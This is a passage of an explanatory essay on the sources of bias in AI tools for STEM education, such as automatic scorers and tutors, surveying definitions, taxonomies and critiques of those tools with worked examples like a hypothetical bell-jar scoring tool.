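# Sources of bias in AI tools for STEM education

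## What bias means in a tool that teaches or grades STEM

Schools and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) courses to score written answers, choose practice problems, tutor students and predict who will struggle. Such a tool is biased when its results deviate systematically from a stated standard. The standard may be statistical (the average score should be right), moral (equal understanding should earn equal credit) or legal (a school may not use a student's race). The source of a bias is the choice or condition in the tool's making or use that causes the deviation.

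### Four kinds of tool

Texas uses an automatic scorer to mark written answers, including short ones in science, on its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a scoring engine marks every answer written in English, and people then score at least a quarter of them again. The agency's *Middle School Science Short Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026) includes an eighth-grade question from spring 2026 in which two forces act on a 10-kilogram cart, 10 newtons east and 8 newtons west. The student must give the net force and the acceleration. The full two points require 2 newtons east and 0.2 m/s². A student who wrote "2 Newtons, 0.2 m/s2" got one point because the direction was missing.

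Adaptive practice systems use a student's earlier answers to pick the next problem. *Integration of AI in STEM Education* (Lodhi and Lodhi, 2025), a literature review, gives Khan Academy as its example. Many adaptive systems rely on knowledge tracing, which estimates from a student's successive answers whether the student has learned a skill.

Language-model tutors converse with students. A language model learns from very large amounts of text and responds to written instructions. ChatGPT's study mode, one such tutor, asks guiding questions when a student brings it a homework problem, whereas ordinary ChatGPT might simply solve the problem.

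Predictors of student success estimate who will fail a course, drop out or graduate. Anderson and colleagues built one for college graduation in 2019. *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a review by Baker and Hawn at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that this predictor worked poorly for indigenous learners, who made up a very small part of its data.

### How people make these tools

Most scorers and predictors are built with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. The makers first choose a construct, the thing they want to measure, such as understanding of forces. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the makers write a rubric that defines what counts as evidence of it. The rubric for the cart question requires units and a direction, so a student who can subtract 8 from 10 and divide by the mass may still lose points.

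Texas then collects answers to field-test questions, which do not count toward anyone's result. People label each answer with the score or category used to train the model. Committees of Texas educators agree on scores for a set of sample answers, and human scorers must study these and pass a qualifying test before they mark anything. The agency told The Austin Chronicle in 2026 that its essay-scoring engines are trained on 3,000 human-scored examples.

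A model works on features, the pieces of information about a student or an answer that it takes as input. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) describes nine scorers built for a physics question. In each, a text-embedding model turned the answer into a long list of numbers, and a classifier turned that list into a score of 0, 1 or 2. Each number is a feature, and few have a meaning that a teacher could name. Predictors tend to have features that are easier to interpret, such as past grades.

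The objective is the quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. With N labelled answers, a typical objective for a scorer is to minimise the average penalty

(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ stands for the features of answer i, yᵢ for its label, f for the model, and L for a penalty that is larger when the model's score misses the label. The target y is a score that some person gave. The student's understanding appears nowhere in the formula, and it affects the result only as far as the people who scored the answers managed to detect it.

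Makers then test the model on answers they kept out of training. Texas requires its engine to agree with human scorers as often as the scorers agree with one another, and to produce a similar spread of scores. The last stage, use, also involves choices. The Texas engine sends an answer to a person when its confidence is low or when the answer's vocabulary does not overlap with that of the training answers, and the person's score stands.

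A language-model tutor is built differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large general collection, with no rubric and no labelled student work. In preference training, people or other models compare possible replies, and the developer adjusts the model toward the replies they favour. Someone then writes a prompt, which gives the particular tutor its standing instructions. OpenAI wrote the instructions for its study mode with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy. In its 2025 launch announcement, *Introducing study mode*, the company said it chose written instructions because it could revise them quickly, and accepted that the tutor would sometimes behave inconsistently. It also said it planned to train the behaviour into its models later.

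Bias in an AI tutor may come from the pretraining text, from the preferences of the people who compared the model's replies during training, or from one sentence in the prompt. A school that writes its own prompt usually can't inspect the other two. A grading tool can also work from a prompt, without training on student work. Feser and Tschisgale, for example, gave the language models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini a prompt containing the experts' scoring scheme and had both score the same physics answers.

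### The bell-jar tool

Suppose a middle school teaches sound with a program that asks, "An electric bell rings inside a glass jar while a pump draws out the air. The sound fades away, although you can still see the hammer hitting the bell. Why?" An answer earns 1 point for saying that sound needs a material to travel through and 1 point for saying that the pump has removed the air. The program's makers trained the scorer on 2,000 answers that teachers had marked.

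The program then uses the score to pick the next exercise. A student who scores 0 repeats a lesson on vibration, one who scores 1 gets a similar question with a hint, and one who scores 2 moves on to sound in solids and liquids.

An English learner, a student still learning the English her school teaches and tests in, writes, "No air in jar so shaking can not go to ear." A classmate writes, "The sound waves are unable to propagate properly because of the conditions inside the jar." A careful physics teacher would give the English learner 2 points and the classmate 0, because the classmate doesn't say what the conditions are. A scorer that had learned to associate textbook vocabulary with high marks could easily reverse those scores.

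### Deviation from which standard?

The broadest useful definition of bias comes from philosophy. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines it as "deviation from a standard", and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London give the example of aerospace engineering, where 7.8% of the workforce were women, a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on a moral standard and on how the figure came about. In their other example, a self-driving car is trained only on data from Pittsburgh. Its model may have no statistical bias for driving in Pittsburgh but a large one for driving in the United States.

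Feser and Tschisgale tested nine trained physics scorers on 116 explanations by ninth-graders in Hamburg. The students explained why an astronaut cannot hear a colleague shout in space but can hear him faintly once their helmets touch. An expert had scored each explanation for physics (0 to 2) and for quality of language (0 to 4, ignoring spelling). One of the scorers marked 17 explanations (14.7%) too low and 18 (15.5%) too high. If most of these errors were of one point, they nearly cancel, and the scorer is close to unbiased by the standard of the average score. But among explanations with the same expert score for physics, the better-written ones were significantly more likely to get too high a mark, so the scorer is biased by the standard that language should not affect a physics score.

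For all eleven scorers (nine trained ones and two language models), answers with weaker language had higher odds of being marked too low. The odds were about 1.3 to 3.9 times as high for each one-point drop in language quality, but the link was statistically significant for only five scorers. The study also used only one question and a small sample, so the consistent direction of the effect is better evidence than its size.

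Baker and Hawn work with a narrower definition. They count an algorithm as biased when its performance is substantially better or worse for one group of students than for another. Its great advantage is that anyone with the right data can check it: find out which students belong to which group, then compare. "Performance" still needs a measure, though, and the choice can settle the verdict. Suppose the makers of the bell-jar tool test it on 100 answers and get these results:

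| | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 | 80 |
| Average score from teachers | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Average score from the tool | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Answers where tool and teacher agree | 17 (85%) | 68 (85%) |

Accuracy by group is the share of a group's answers on which the tool's score equals the label. Here it is 85% for both groups, so a maker who measures performance by accuracy will report no bias. The mean score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, which researchers compare between human and machine scoring. The teachers' gap is 1.20 − 0.90 = 0.30 points. The tool's gap is 1.20 − 0.75 = 0.45. All three errors on English learners' answers were a point too low, while the twelve errors on other students' answers fell evenly on both sides. The tool has widened the gap by half without any difference in accuracy. (Statisticians have several more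 criteria of fairness, some of which cannot hold at the same time.)

Researchers on science scoring use "bias" in yet another way. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on eighth-graders' answers to California's state science test, also marked from 0 to 2. They looked for bias by comparing the accuracy of models trained on different mixtures of students, and measured that accuracy over all the test answers together. English learners were about 15% of the students, so a scorer could do well on that measure and still score them badly. The mean score gap, which the study treats separately and calls disparity, is more informative. On the questions with the most data, the median gap between English learners and other students was almost the same in the human scores (0.539 points) as in the scores of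 a model trained on the natural mixture (0.543). Because the comparison takes the human scores as its baseline, it can't show whether the gap in those scores was right.

Baker and Hawn's definition has the same limitation. They describe a hypothetical model that predicts school violence from records in which staff wrote up students of one race for behaviour they overlooked in students of another. Such a model could match its labels equally well for both groups and so count as unbiased. Their review also deliberately leaves out bias in the design of lessons and activities. The philosophers' definition is therefore better for tracing sources of bias, provided that anyone who claims a bias names the standard. Performance by group is one of several standards, and often the easiest to check.

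### Harms of allocation and of representation

A deviation matters mostly because of its effect on students. Researchers commonly distinguish allocative harms, in which a group loses out on an opportunity or resource, from representational harms, in which a system portrays a group negatively or leaves it out. In a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Baker, Hawn and Lee give the example of a predictor of high-school dropout. If its recall, the share of at-risk students that it finds, is 20% poorer for a disadvantaged group, many students in that group who need help will not get it. If its precision is 20% poorer, meaning more of the students it flags were never at risk, members of the group will receive interventions they did not need, which at best wastes their time.

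In the bell-jar tool, the allocative harm is that the English learner with the right answer repeats the lesson on vibration while her classmate goes on to sound in solids. A language-model tutor might cause a representational harm if it wrote the school's practice problems and made every engineer in them a man. No score would change, so a test of scoring accuracy would miss this harm.

### Two inferences, both indirect

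Bias in these tools is partly a problem of knowledge, because neither a student's understanding nor the tool's fairness can be observed directly. The tool estimates what a student understands from a sentence, a click or a past grade. Its makers judge whether it does this fairly by comparing its output with labels, but each label is also one person's inference from the same sentence.

To check their labels, Feser and Tschisgale had a second expert independently score about a third of the explanations. The two experts agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92 for physics, where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that they applied the scoring scheme in the same way. But both may have read clumsy sentences as weak physics, a habit that earlier studies have found in STEM teachers. Feser and Tschisgale therefore don't treat their expert scores as definitive ground truth (labels treated as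 correct).

Texas has had the same difficulty on a much larger scale, in reading rather than science. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that schools asked for 64,489 reviews of reading scores in spring 2026, three times as many as the year before, and that the state raised more than 13,300 scores. The scoring engine had given 58% of the scores that rose, and people had given the other 42%. Those percentages don't show whether the engine or the human scorers were less accurate, because people get the borderline answers that the engine passes on, schools choose which answers to send back, and the corrected score is another human judgment.

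The bell-jar tool makes matters worse because its scores also decide what evidence it collects next. The English learner it sends back to the lesson on vibration does not get the question about sound in solids, so has no chance to give the answer that would show the first score was wrong.

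## How philosophers and sociologists classify the sources

Suppose the bell-jar tool gives 0 points to the English learner who wrote "No air in jar so shaking can not go to ear", although a careful physics teacher would give her 2. Her teacher complains, and the makers have to find the source of the error. Philosophers and computer scientists have published several schemes for classifying such sources. The schemes use different principles, so the same error can fall into different categories, each of which suggests a different repair. Sociologists of technology tend to doubt that the makers need these categories. They ask who had the power to decide how the tool would work.

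### The principle behind each scheme

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), sorted biases by their origin. Preexisting bias exists independently of the system, usually before anyone builds it, in society or in its designers. Technical bias comes from the technology, for example from small screens that hide some options or formal rules that capture a complex concept badly. Emergent bias appears once people use the finished system, for instance when it gives written instructions to people who can't read.

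The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, considers this classification a good starting point but too coarse. She gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they were likely to get more repairs. The bias was preexisting because wealth was already unequal, technical because the app needed a certain kind of phone, and emergent because the designers misjudged what users would own.

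Danks and London classify sources of bias by where the deviation from a standard enters. Three of the five sources in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* are technical. Training data bias comes from examples that deviate from the standard for the job. Focus bias comes from using information the algorithm ought not to use, or from ignoring information that would have helped. Processing bias comes from the calculation itself, as when a developer deliberately picks a method that is slightly wrong on average because its results vary less on small samples. The other two sources arise in use. Transfer context bias occurs when someone uses a tool outside the setting it was made for, and interpretation bias occurs when a user takes its output to mean something it doesn't. For example, a teacher might read a 0 as "does not understand sound" when the scorer measured only how closely the answer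 resembles others that earned 0.

Danks and London use all five terms neutrally, and sometimes a maker can only choose between biases. If a student's home language improves a prediction but the law forbids using it, the maker must either break the legal standard by including it or depart from the statistical one by leaving it out.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, classify sources of bias by the stage at which people make value judgements. They follow one example, a university that predicts "student success", through four stages.

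The first stage, problem specification, turns a vague aim into something a computer can predict. Success might mean grades, later salary, the prestige of an employer or the respect of fellow students. Suppose the university picks first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties that year. Code that predicts those grades would then work against minority students if used to award financial aid, but might work in their favour if used to assign extra tutoring.

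At the data stage, the records may accurately reflect a university where racism has held some students back, or they may be inaccurate or incomplete. A survey of students' needs handed out at the counselling service will miss students who never go there, and no record shows how rejected applicants would have done. In modelling and validation, developers choose which errors matter most. They can reduce errors overall or concentrate on reducing the number of students whom the model wrongly marks as needing no help. At deployment, staff may believe that the tool predicts low grades when its developers built it to predict dropout. Students who learn that only those below a certain average get support have a reason to let their grades slip.

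Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, also follow a tool's life cycle but divide it more finely. The two computer scientists had objected in an earlier version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), that "training data bias" lumps together many distinct problems. They now name seven sources, which in the bell-jar tool might look like this:

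- Historical bias: the data are accurate, but they describe a state of affairs that the tool should not perpetuate. English learners have had less physics teaching, so fewer of their answers are right.
- Representation bias: few of the 2,000 training answers come from English learners.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label is a poor stand-in for the construct, or a poorer one for some students. The teachers' marks partly reflect grammar.
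- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups whose answers need different readings. "Shaking" may be an English learner's word for vibration and a fluent student's vague guess.
- Learning bias: a modelling choice, such as the objective, widens the differences in performance.
- Evaluation bias: the test answers don't represent the students who will use the tool, or the chosen measure hides how badly it serves some of them.
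- Deployment bias: people use the tool for a problem it was not built to solve, as when a school turns practice scores into report-card grades.

### One wrong score in four schemes

Several different mistakes could have produced the English learner's 0, so the number alone isn't enough to classify it. The table lists five possible causes and where each falls under the schemes' definitions.

| Cause of the 0 | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Danks and London | Fazelpour and Danks | Suresh and Guttag |
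|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers marked down correct answers in clumsy English | Preexisting | Training data | Data | Measurement |
| Few training answers came from English learners | Unclear, as with Street Bump | Training data | Data | Representation |
| The makers required the word "medium" for full marks | Technical | No clear place | Problem specification | Measurement |
| Training minimised the average error over all students | Technical | Processing | Modelling and validation | Learning |
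| The school's students differ from those who supplied the answers | Emergent | Transfer context or training data | Deployment | Representation |

The schemes agree most about the objective. For the teachers' marks, Friedman and Nissenbaum's category refers to the attitude the teachers brought with them, while the others refer to the place where that attitude entered the tool. Suresh and Guttag note this overlap, writing that preexisting bias might count as historical bias when it consists of stereotypes in society, whereas the prejudice of the people who label data is measurement bias. The makers of the bell-jar tool can have 2,000 answers marked again, though they can't change what society thinks of students with accents.

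Danks and London's list begins with the training data, so it leaves out the earlier decision about what the tool should look for, such as the rule about "medium". They did not claim that the list was complete.

The schemes conflict when the tool moves to a new school. Danks and London admit that the line between transfer context and training data is fine, and that the intended use decides on which side a case falls. Suppose the makers collected their answers from schools with hardly any English learners. If they sold the tool for schools of that kind and another school bought it anyway, the 0 comes from transfer context. If they advertised it for every middle school in the country, the same 0 from the same model comes from training data. The category therefore depends on how the makers marketed the tool, and it determines whether the school should stop using the tool or the makers should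 collect better data. Suresh and Guttag would classify both cases as representation bias, which is convenient for an engineer but doesn't identify who was at fault.

Interpretation and deployment bias explain what happens after the 0, such as a term's grade based on it, but not the 0 itself. Evaluation bias explains why nobody noticed. It becomes a cause when makers use a test to choose between models, because a test with no English learners can then favour the model that serves them worst.

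### The category and the repair

Suresh and Guttag justify their distinctions with two stories. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on job applications that people have rated, and it rarely recommends women. He adds many more rated applications from women, but nothing changes. The medical model had too few examples of women, whereas the hiring model had learned from ratings that were unfair to women, and the added ratings were unfair in the same way.

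They also write the life cycle as a chain of functions, which makes it easier to see why a fix fails. In the bell-jar tool, let X be what a student expresses in an answer and Y be how well she understands sound. A sampling function s picks the answers the makers collect. A function r turns each answer into features X′, and a function t turns understanding into a teacher's mark Y′. The model f learns to predict Y′ from X′, a function k measures how well f performs, and a function h represents how the teacher and school use the score.

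Representation bias arises in the choice of population or in s, measurement bias in r or t, aggregation and learning bias in f, evaluation bias in k or the test data, and deployment bias in h. Historical bias is already present in X and Y before anything is measured. Collecting more answers changes s but not t, so proposing it as a fix assumes that the marks are sound.

A little arithmetic shows what happens when they are not. Suppose teachers gave 2 points to 60% of the correct answers in clumsy English and 1 point to the other 40%. If the model can recognise such answers and training minimises the average squared error, its best prediction for them is the average mark:

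0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Ten times as many answers marked by the same teachers would make the estimate of 1.6 more precise but no closer to 2. If the teachers had marked every answer correctly but the training set had included only five answers of this kind, the prediction might have been far off because there was too little data, and more answers would have moved it towards 2.

When nobody can remove the original bias, Danks and London also suggest offsetting it with a second one. Makers who knew that the marks for these answers averaged 0.4 too low could add 0.4 to the predictions. But they would have to know the size of the error, and if they knew that, they could often have corrected the labels instead. They would also have to know which answers to raise. Using students' status as English learners to decide might break a legal or moral rule, which would be focus bias by another standard.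 It would also raise the scores of English learners whose marks were already right.

Suresh and Guttag deliberately omit a table matching biases to remedies because they don't want to imply that a general set of solutions exists. One reason for caution is that the stages are connected. If the objective makes the model neglect small groups, for example, adding answers from those groups may help even though the fault lies in the objective.

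### Can the algorithm itself be biased?

All four schemes include sources of bias other than the data. Some prominent AI researchers have disagreed. In June 2020, people were sharing an image in which a program that sharpens blurred photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from Senegal.

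The neutrality thesis is an older and more general idea. Fazelpour and Danks describe it as the view that technological artifacts don't embody values, and only their use is open to moral judgement. On this view, a hammer isn't biased even if somebody uses it in a biased way, and an algorithm should be at least as neutral because it is mathematics.

They give two arguments against the thesis. The first is that a technology makes certain decisions possible and so embodies the view that those decisions are worth making. Its existence can favour one group over another regardless of its content. For instance, a cheap tool for scoring written explanations may lead a school to assign more of them, which is harder on students who are still learning to write English. The second is that developers nearly always optimise an algorithm for some measure of success. Choosing that measure means deciding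 that some kinds of performance matter more than others, and the algorithm then promotes those kinds.

The second argument seems right, but critics of AI sometimes conclude too much from it. It shows that every objective embodies a value, but that value could be a good one, such as giving equal credit for equal understanding, and then the tool would have no bias by that moral standard. To show that a value-laden tool is biased, the critic still has to name a standard and show that the tool deviates from it.

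*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes a functional account from philosophy, in which a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. The human visual system, for example, assumes that light comes from above. Without some such assumption, it could not determine whether a shaded circle bulges or sinks. A scorer trained on 2,000 answers likewise needs bias in this neutral sense to score a new answer, and that bias may or may not be harmful.

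Stinson gives the most detailed reply to the claim that only data can be biased, starting with what "algorithm" means. If it means bare mathematics, calling it biased makes no more sense than calling 2 + 2 = 4 biased, but a whole automated system used by a police force or a school clearly might be. Stinson argues for a meaning in between that is common in computer science, namely a set of rules for a particular task. The same rules can be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another.

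Alphabetical order is an example. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area assigned online students to virtual classes by surname and then couldn't hire teachers fast enough. Students whose surnames began with Z, overwhelmingly Chinese-Canadian, had to wait an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate and complete, so correcting the data, which LeCun's view would suggest, would not have helped. Stinson also supervised a hall at a large mathematics examination where about 80 students had surnames beginning with Z, all but one of them Asian. Alphabetical order did no harm there because these students had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

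A demonstration by Ghadiri and colleagues, which Stinson also cites, makes the point with k-means, a standard method for dividing data into k clusters. Here is a small version of it. A program must produce two editions of a lesson on sound, and it has placed 100 students on a scale of how much help they need with reading. Of the 96 fluent speakers, 48 are at 0 and 48 at 10. The four English learners are at 23. The method measures the distance from each student to the nearest edition, squares it, and puts the two editions where the sum of these squares is smallest:

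- Editions at 0 and 11: 48 × 1² + 4 × 12² = 624
- Editions at 5 and 23: 96 × 5² = 2,400

The clustering algorithm chooses 0 and 11, which suits every fluent speaker exactly or almost exactly but leaves each English learner 12 points from the nearest edition. Every number in the data is correct, so the outcome comes from the decision to minimise the total. That decision isn't obviously wrong, because the alternative gives 96 students a slightly unsuitable edition to spare four a very unsuitable one, and arithmetic alone can't show which is fairer. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective so that each group got its own cluster.

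A more serious case gave Stinson's paper its title. When the United Kingdom cancelled its 2020 A-level examinations, on which university places depend, because of COVID-19, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given. Students at fee-paying schools tended to gain, and students at state schools in poor neighbourhoods tended to lose. Some who had A* in their mock examinations received a C and lost places at elite universities. At the protests that followed, students shouted "Fuck the algorithm".

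Stinson argues that the main problem was how tightly the model tied individual students to their school's past results, not the historical records themselves. The records covered every school, and standardised examinations are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. Considering a school's past results was not unreasonable either. But if nobody at a school had ever earned an A*, the model could not predict one for any student there, however good that student's own record was, and more years of the school's results would not have changed this.

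A defender of the data-only view could reply that people designed that rule, so the bias was theirs. Stinson separates where a bias is located in a system from who is responsible for it. The bias in the A-level grades was located in the model, though people were responsible for it. This distinction removes much of the disagreement, and the rest is largely about what "algorithm" means. LeCun is right if it means a general-purpose learning method considered apart from any task. But nobody grades students with such a method, and Stinson's meaning is more useful to someone repairing a tool because it includes the objective and the constraints, which can be changed.

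### Accounts that begin with power

The schemes so far focus mainly on the choices people make. The political theorist Langdon Winner focused instead on technologies in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* As Stinson summarises it, a technology can be political because somebody designed it to settle a political issue, or because it requires, or is strongly compatible with, a particular kind of political relationship. Stinson puts the objective of maximising average accuracy in the second group, because it fits well with arrangements that put the majority's needs first.

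*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses the sociology of technology to criticise research on fair machine learning. Computer scientists learn to practise abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of an institution such as a school or a court, of which a program is only one part. They describe five traps that people fall into when they overlook this.

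The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. One example is a tool that advises judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. Its makers may guarantee a limit on racial disparity, but the guarantee means little if judges follow the advice only some of the time.

The same thing could happen with the bell-jar tool. On its 100 test answers, the 20 English learners averaged 0.30 points below the 80 fluent students in the teachers' marks, and further below in the tool's. Suppose the makers improve the tool until its averages match the teachers', but teachers add a point whenever a student successfully objects to a score, and the only eight students who do so are fluent. The fluent students' average rises by 8/80, or 0.10, so the gap in the classroom becomes 0.40, while a test of the tool alone would still show the same 0.30 gap as the teachers'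 marks.

The portability trap is the belief that a tool that works in one setting will also work in another. Selbst and colleagues compare this mistake to that of French engineers who sent generators and light bulbs to West Africa without considering how villages would share the power or pay for it. The trap resembles Danks and London's transfer context, but Selbst and colleagues blame the training of programmers, who learn to regard reusable code as better code.

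The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can fully capture fairness. Fairness depends partly on procedure. For example, firing an employee because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. Similarly, a score of 1 might be fair if the student got it for leaving out half the explanation, and unfair if she got it because the marker disliked her grammar.

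The ripple effect trap is the failure to see that a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Teachers who have a scorer for short written answers might set fewer experiments and oral explanations because it can't mark them. The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best solution may involve no technology. A teacher could ask the English learner to explain the silent bell aloud.

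The stage schemes already cover several of these traps. Suresh and Guttag cite the framing trap in their account of deployment bias, and Fazelpour and Danks observe that the decision to use a predictive algorithm can itself change how an institution works. Solutionism fits least well, because anyone who looks for bias by starting with a tool's data and ending with its use has already assumed that there will be a tool.

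Milagros Miceli and colleagues, in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), apply a similar criticism to data. They want researchers to look beyond bias in datasets to the power relations behind them, including the working conditions of the people who label data and the demands of the companies that commission the work. The teachers who marked the 2,000 answers on sound, for example, may have had strict instructions and only a few seconds for each answer. Researchers who looked only for bias in the labels would trace it to the teachers and miss whoever wrote the instructions and set the pace.

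Anna Lauren Hoffmann, whom Fazelpour and Danks cite among the critics of the standard technical approach to fairness, objects to searching for separate sources of bias. In *Where Fairness Fails* (2019), she argues that anti-discrimination thinking focuses on individual bad actors, and that researchers on algorithmic fairness have copied this habit by looking for bad data or bad algorithms. Both approaches leave in place the hierarchy that advantages some people and disadvantages others. If Hoffmann is right, a maker could correct every item in the table above and the English learner would still attend a school that treats her English as a defect.

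In *Can AI be Racist?*, Tina Cheuk (2021) applies a raciolinguistic analysis to science scoring, examining how judgements about language and judgements about race support each other. She argues that science assessments already reward certain ways of using language, and that machine learning embeds that preference further.

In the account given by Gouvea's (2024) review, *Ethical Dilemmas in Current Uses of AI in Science Education*, the argument starts with assessment developers, who define success narrowly by the language conventions of white speakers. Human markers can at least use context to make sense of an unexpected phrase, but a statistical model is likely to class it as irrelevant or wrong. Teachers then see which kinds of language the model rates as weak and adjust their own judgments to match. Cheuk wants developers to document which students are in their data and how results differ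 between groups. She also wants critical scholars on the research teams. The schemes that classify bias by stage have no category for who takes part in the decisions.

### Does the search by stages hide who decides?

Gouvea describes a dispute that tests the sociologists' objection. In *Applying Machine Learning to Automatically Assess Scientific Models*, Zhai, He and Krajcik (2022) trained automatic scorers on middle-school students' drawings and written explanations of how particle movement changes with temperature. One task asked what happens to red dye dropped into dishes of water at different temperatures. The scorers agreed fairly well with human markers on test answers, with kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, ranging from 0.64 to 0.82. The researchers traced the mismatches to unexpected features, such as the direction of an arrow, a redundant label or a cup drawn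 around the particles.

The study did well at tracing the error, identifying features of the drawings that the scorer handled badly. The researchers considered constraining the tasks further "to reduce the diversity of students' responses". Li and colleagues objected in 2023 that classroom assessment is meant to show teachers the range of students' ideas, and that a tool that recognises only the expected ones defeats this purpose.

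The sociologists have a point here. The developers knew the source of the problem, but that didn't settle whether students should draw more like the training examples or the scorer should be trained to read more kinds of drawings. The first option puts the burden on students and the second puts it on developers. When developers choose on their own and describe the change as an improvement in accuracy, a decision about whose work counts can look like a technical adjustment.

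But the sociologists' account does not replace the search. Even if Cheuk is entirely right that one narrow idea of scientific English has shaped the wording of the question, the rubric, the marks and the model, a school district that accepts this still has to decide how to spend its money. If it pays for 10,000 more answers from English learners and sends them to the same markers, the predicted score for a correct answer in clumsy English stays at 1.6. To avoid that mistake, somebody has to find out that the marks are the problem. Suresh and Guttag also expect regulators and the people a system affects to use their framework to question it, so people other than the makers can carry out the search. Stinson's distinction helps again, since an investigator can ask at each stage what went wrong and who had the authority to do otherwise. The only question that has to come before the search is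 whether to build the tool at all.

Defenders of automatic scoring also reply that human judgement is biased. In a 2023 response to Li and colleagues, Zhai and Nehm argued that the criticisms apply to almost all assessments and denied that AI makes the problems worse. Fazelpour and Danks likewise hold that even a biased algorithm can be better than the human practice it replaces. It is fair to ask for this comparison, because replacing a biased automatic scorer with a more biased human marker does not help an English learner.

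Comparing a machine with a teacher needs care, because the teacher may know the student and be able to ask what she meant by "shaking". A scorer trained on the marks of a teacher who marks down clumsy English also repeats that pattern in every school that buys it, well beyond the teacher's own classes.

The reply also weakens the usual evidence for the tools, which is their agreement with human markers. For *Pedagogical Responsibility in the Age of AI*, Watkins (2025) recorded eight education students at Vanderbilt University discussing the agreement figures from the dye study. One, whom Watkins calls Leo, supported automatic scoring partly because opposing it felt like "resisting the future". Another, Esme, also expected schools to use it, but said that the scorer and the human markers follow the same norm, so of course they agree. "It doesn't mean that they're assessing student understanding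 well", she said. If Zhai and Nehm are right that human assessment shares the machine's faults, a high kappa between the two can't show that either is free of them.

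## Deciding what the tool should measure

Because a model can't be trained directly on "understanding" or "success", its makers substitute a quantity that a school records or a person can assign, such as a course grade or a rubric score. This quantity is the model's target variable. Makers choose it during the stage that Fazelpour and Danks call problem specification, usually before they collect any data, and collecting more data can't fix a poor choice.

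### First-year or second-year grades

When it awards financial aid, Fazelpour and Danks's university could penalise minority students less for a hard first year by predicting second-year grades instead.

Suppose applicants A and B are competing for the last scholarship. On a four-point scale, students with A's background have averaged 2.6 in their first year and 3.4 in their second, while students with B's background have averaged 3.0 and 3.1. A model that predicts first-year grades ranks B higher, and a model that predicts second-year grades ranks A higher. Both models can be accurate, so the outcome depends on which year someone at the university picked, perhaps because those records were easier to get.

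Second-year grades also have a drawback, because they exist only for students who stayed. The model learns nothing from students who left after a hard first year, some of whom might have stayed with a scholarship.

Fazelpour and Danks note that groups with different interests often bargain over what a tool should measure. They also think these disagreements can be harder to settle than those over policy. A dean who wants a higher graduation rate and a dean who wants to make up for past discrimination might both vote for a free tutoring centre. But if each had to define success for a model, their definitions would almost always produce different models.

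### Goals that the target leaves out

Omitted payoff bias arises when people want several things from a decision but the model's target includes only some of them. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a model that predicts which students are at risk of low grades. Using this model naturally leads a university to help individuals, and the university may neglect aims that concern whole groups, such as diversity.

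The same thing can happen in a practice program. Suppose the bell-jar program must choose between a vocabulary drill and an experiment with a string telephone. The drill raises a student's quiz result by 6 points and her ability to explain an unfamiliar case by 1. The experiment raises her quiz result by 4 points and her ability to explain by 5. A school that values both equally would choose the experiment, because its total gain is 9 points and the drill's is 7, but a program whose target is the quiz result chooses the drill.

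The program may have predicted both quiz results exactly, so a test of its predictions would not reveal any problem. If the program assigns extra practice to students with low scores, those students will also lose the most, because they will do the most drills.

### Language as evidence of understanding

STEM teachers have a more basic problem with the target, which is that they mostly learn what students understand by reading what they write. A simple equation shows how fluency can pass for knowledge. Let U be a student's understanding of sound, L the quality of her language and S her score:

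S = U + bL

The number b is how much the score changes for each point of difference in language. If b is 0.25, two students who have the same understanding of sound but differ by two points in language will score half a point apart. Score differences that come from something other than the construct are called construct-irrelevant variance, and here they come from the term bL.

Whether language is relevant depends on what the makers want to measure. A course in scientific writing would rightly give language weight. A rubric that requires the word "medium" measures vocabulary too, even if its makers wanted to measure only physics.

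### The spacewalk study

Feser and Tschisgale tried to measure how much language affects automatic scores in physics. They used 116 student explanations from an earlier project on how physics teachers mark. The explanations, which averaged 35 words, addressed why an astronaut's shout carries only when two helmets touch. Students in seven classes at four schools had written them in German during ordinary lessons.

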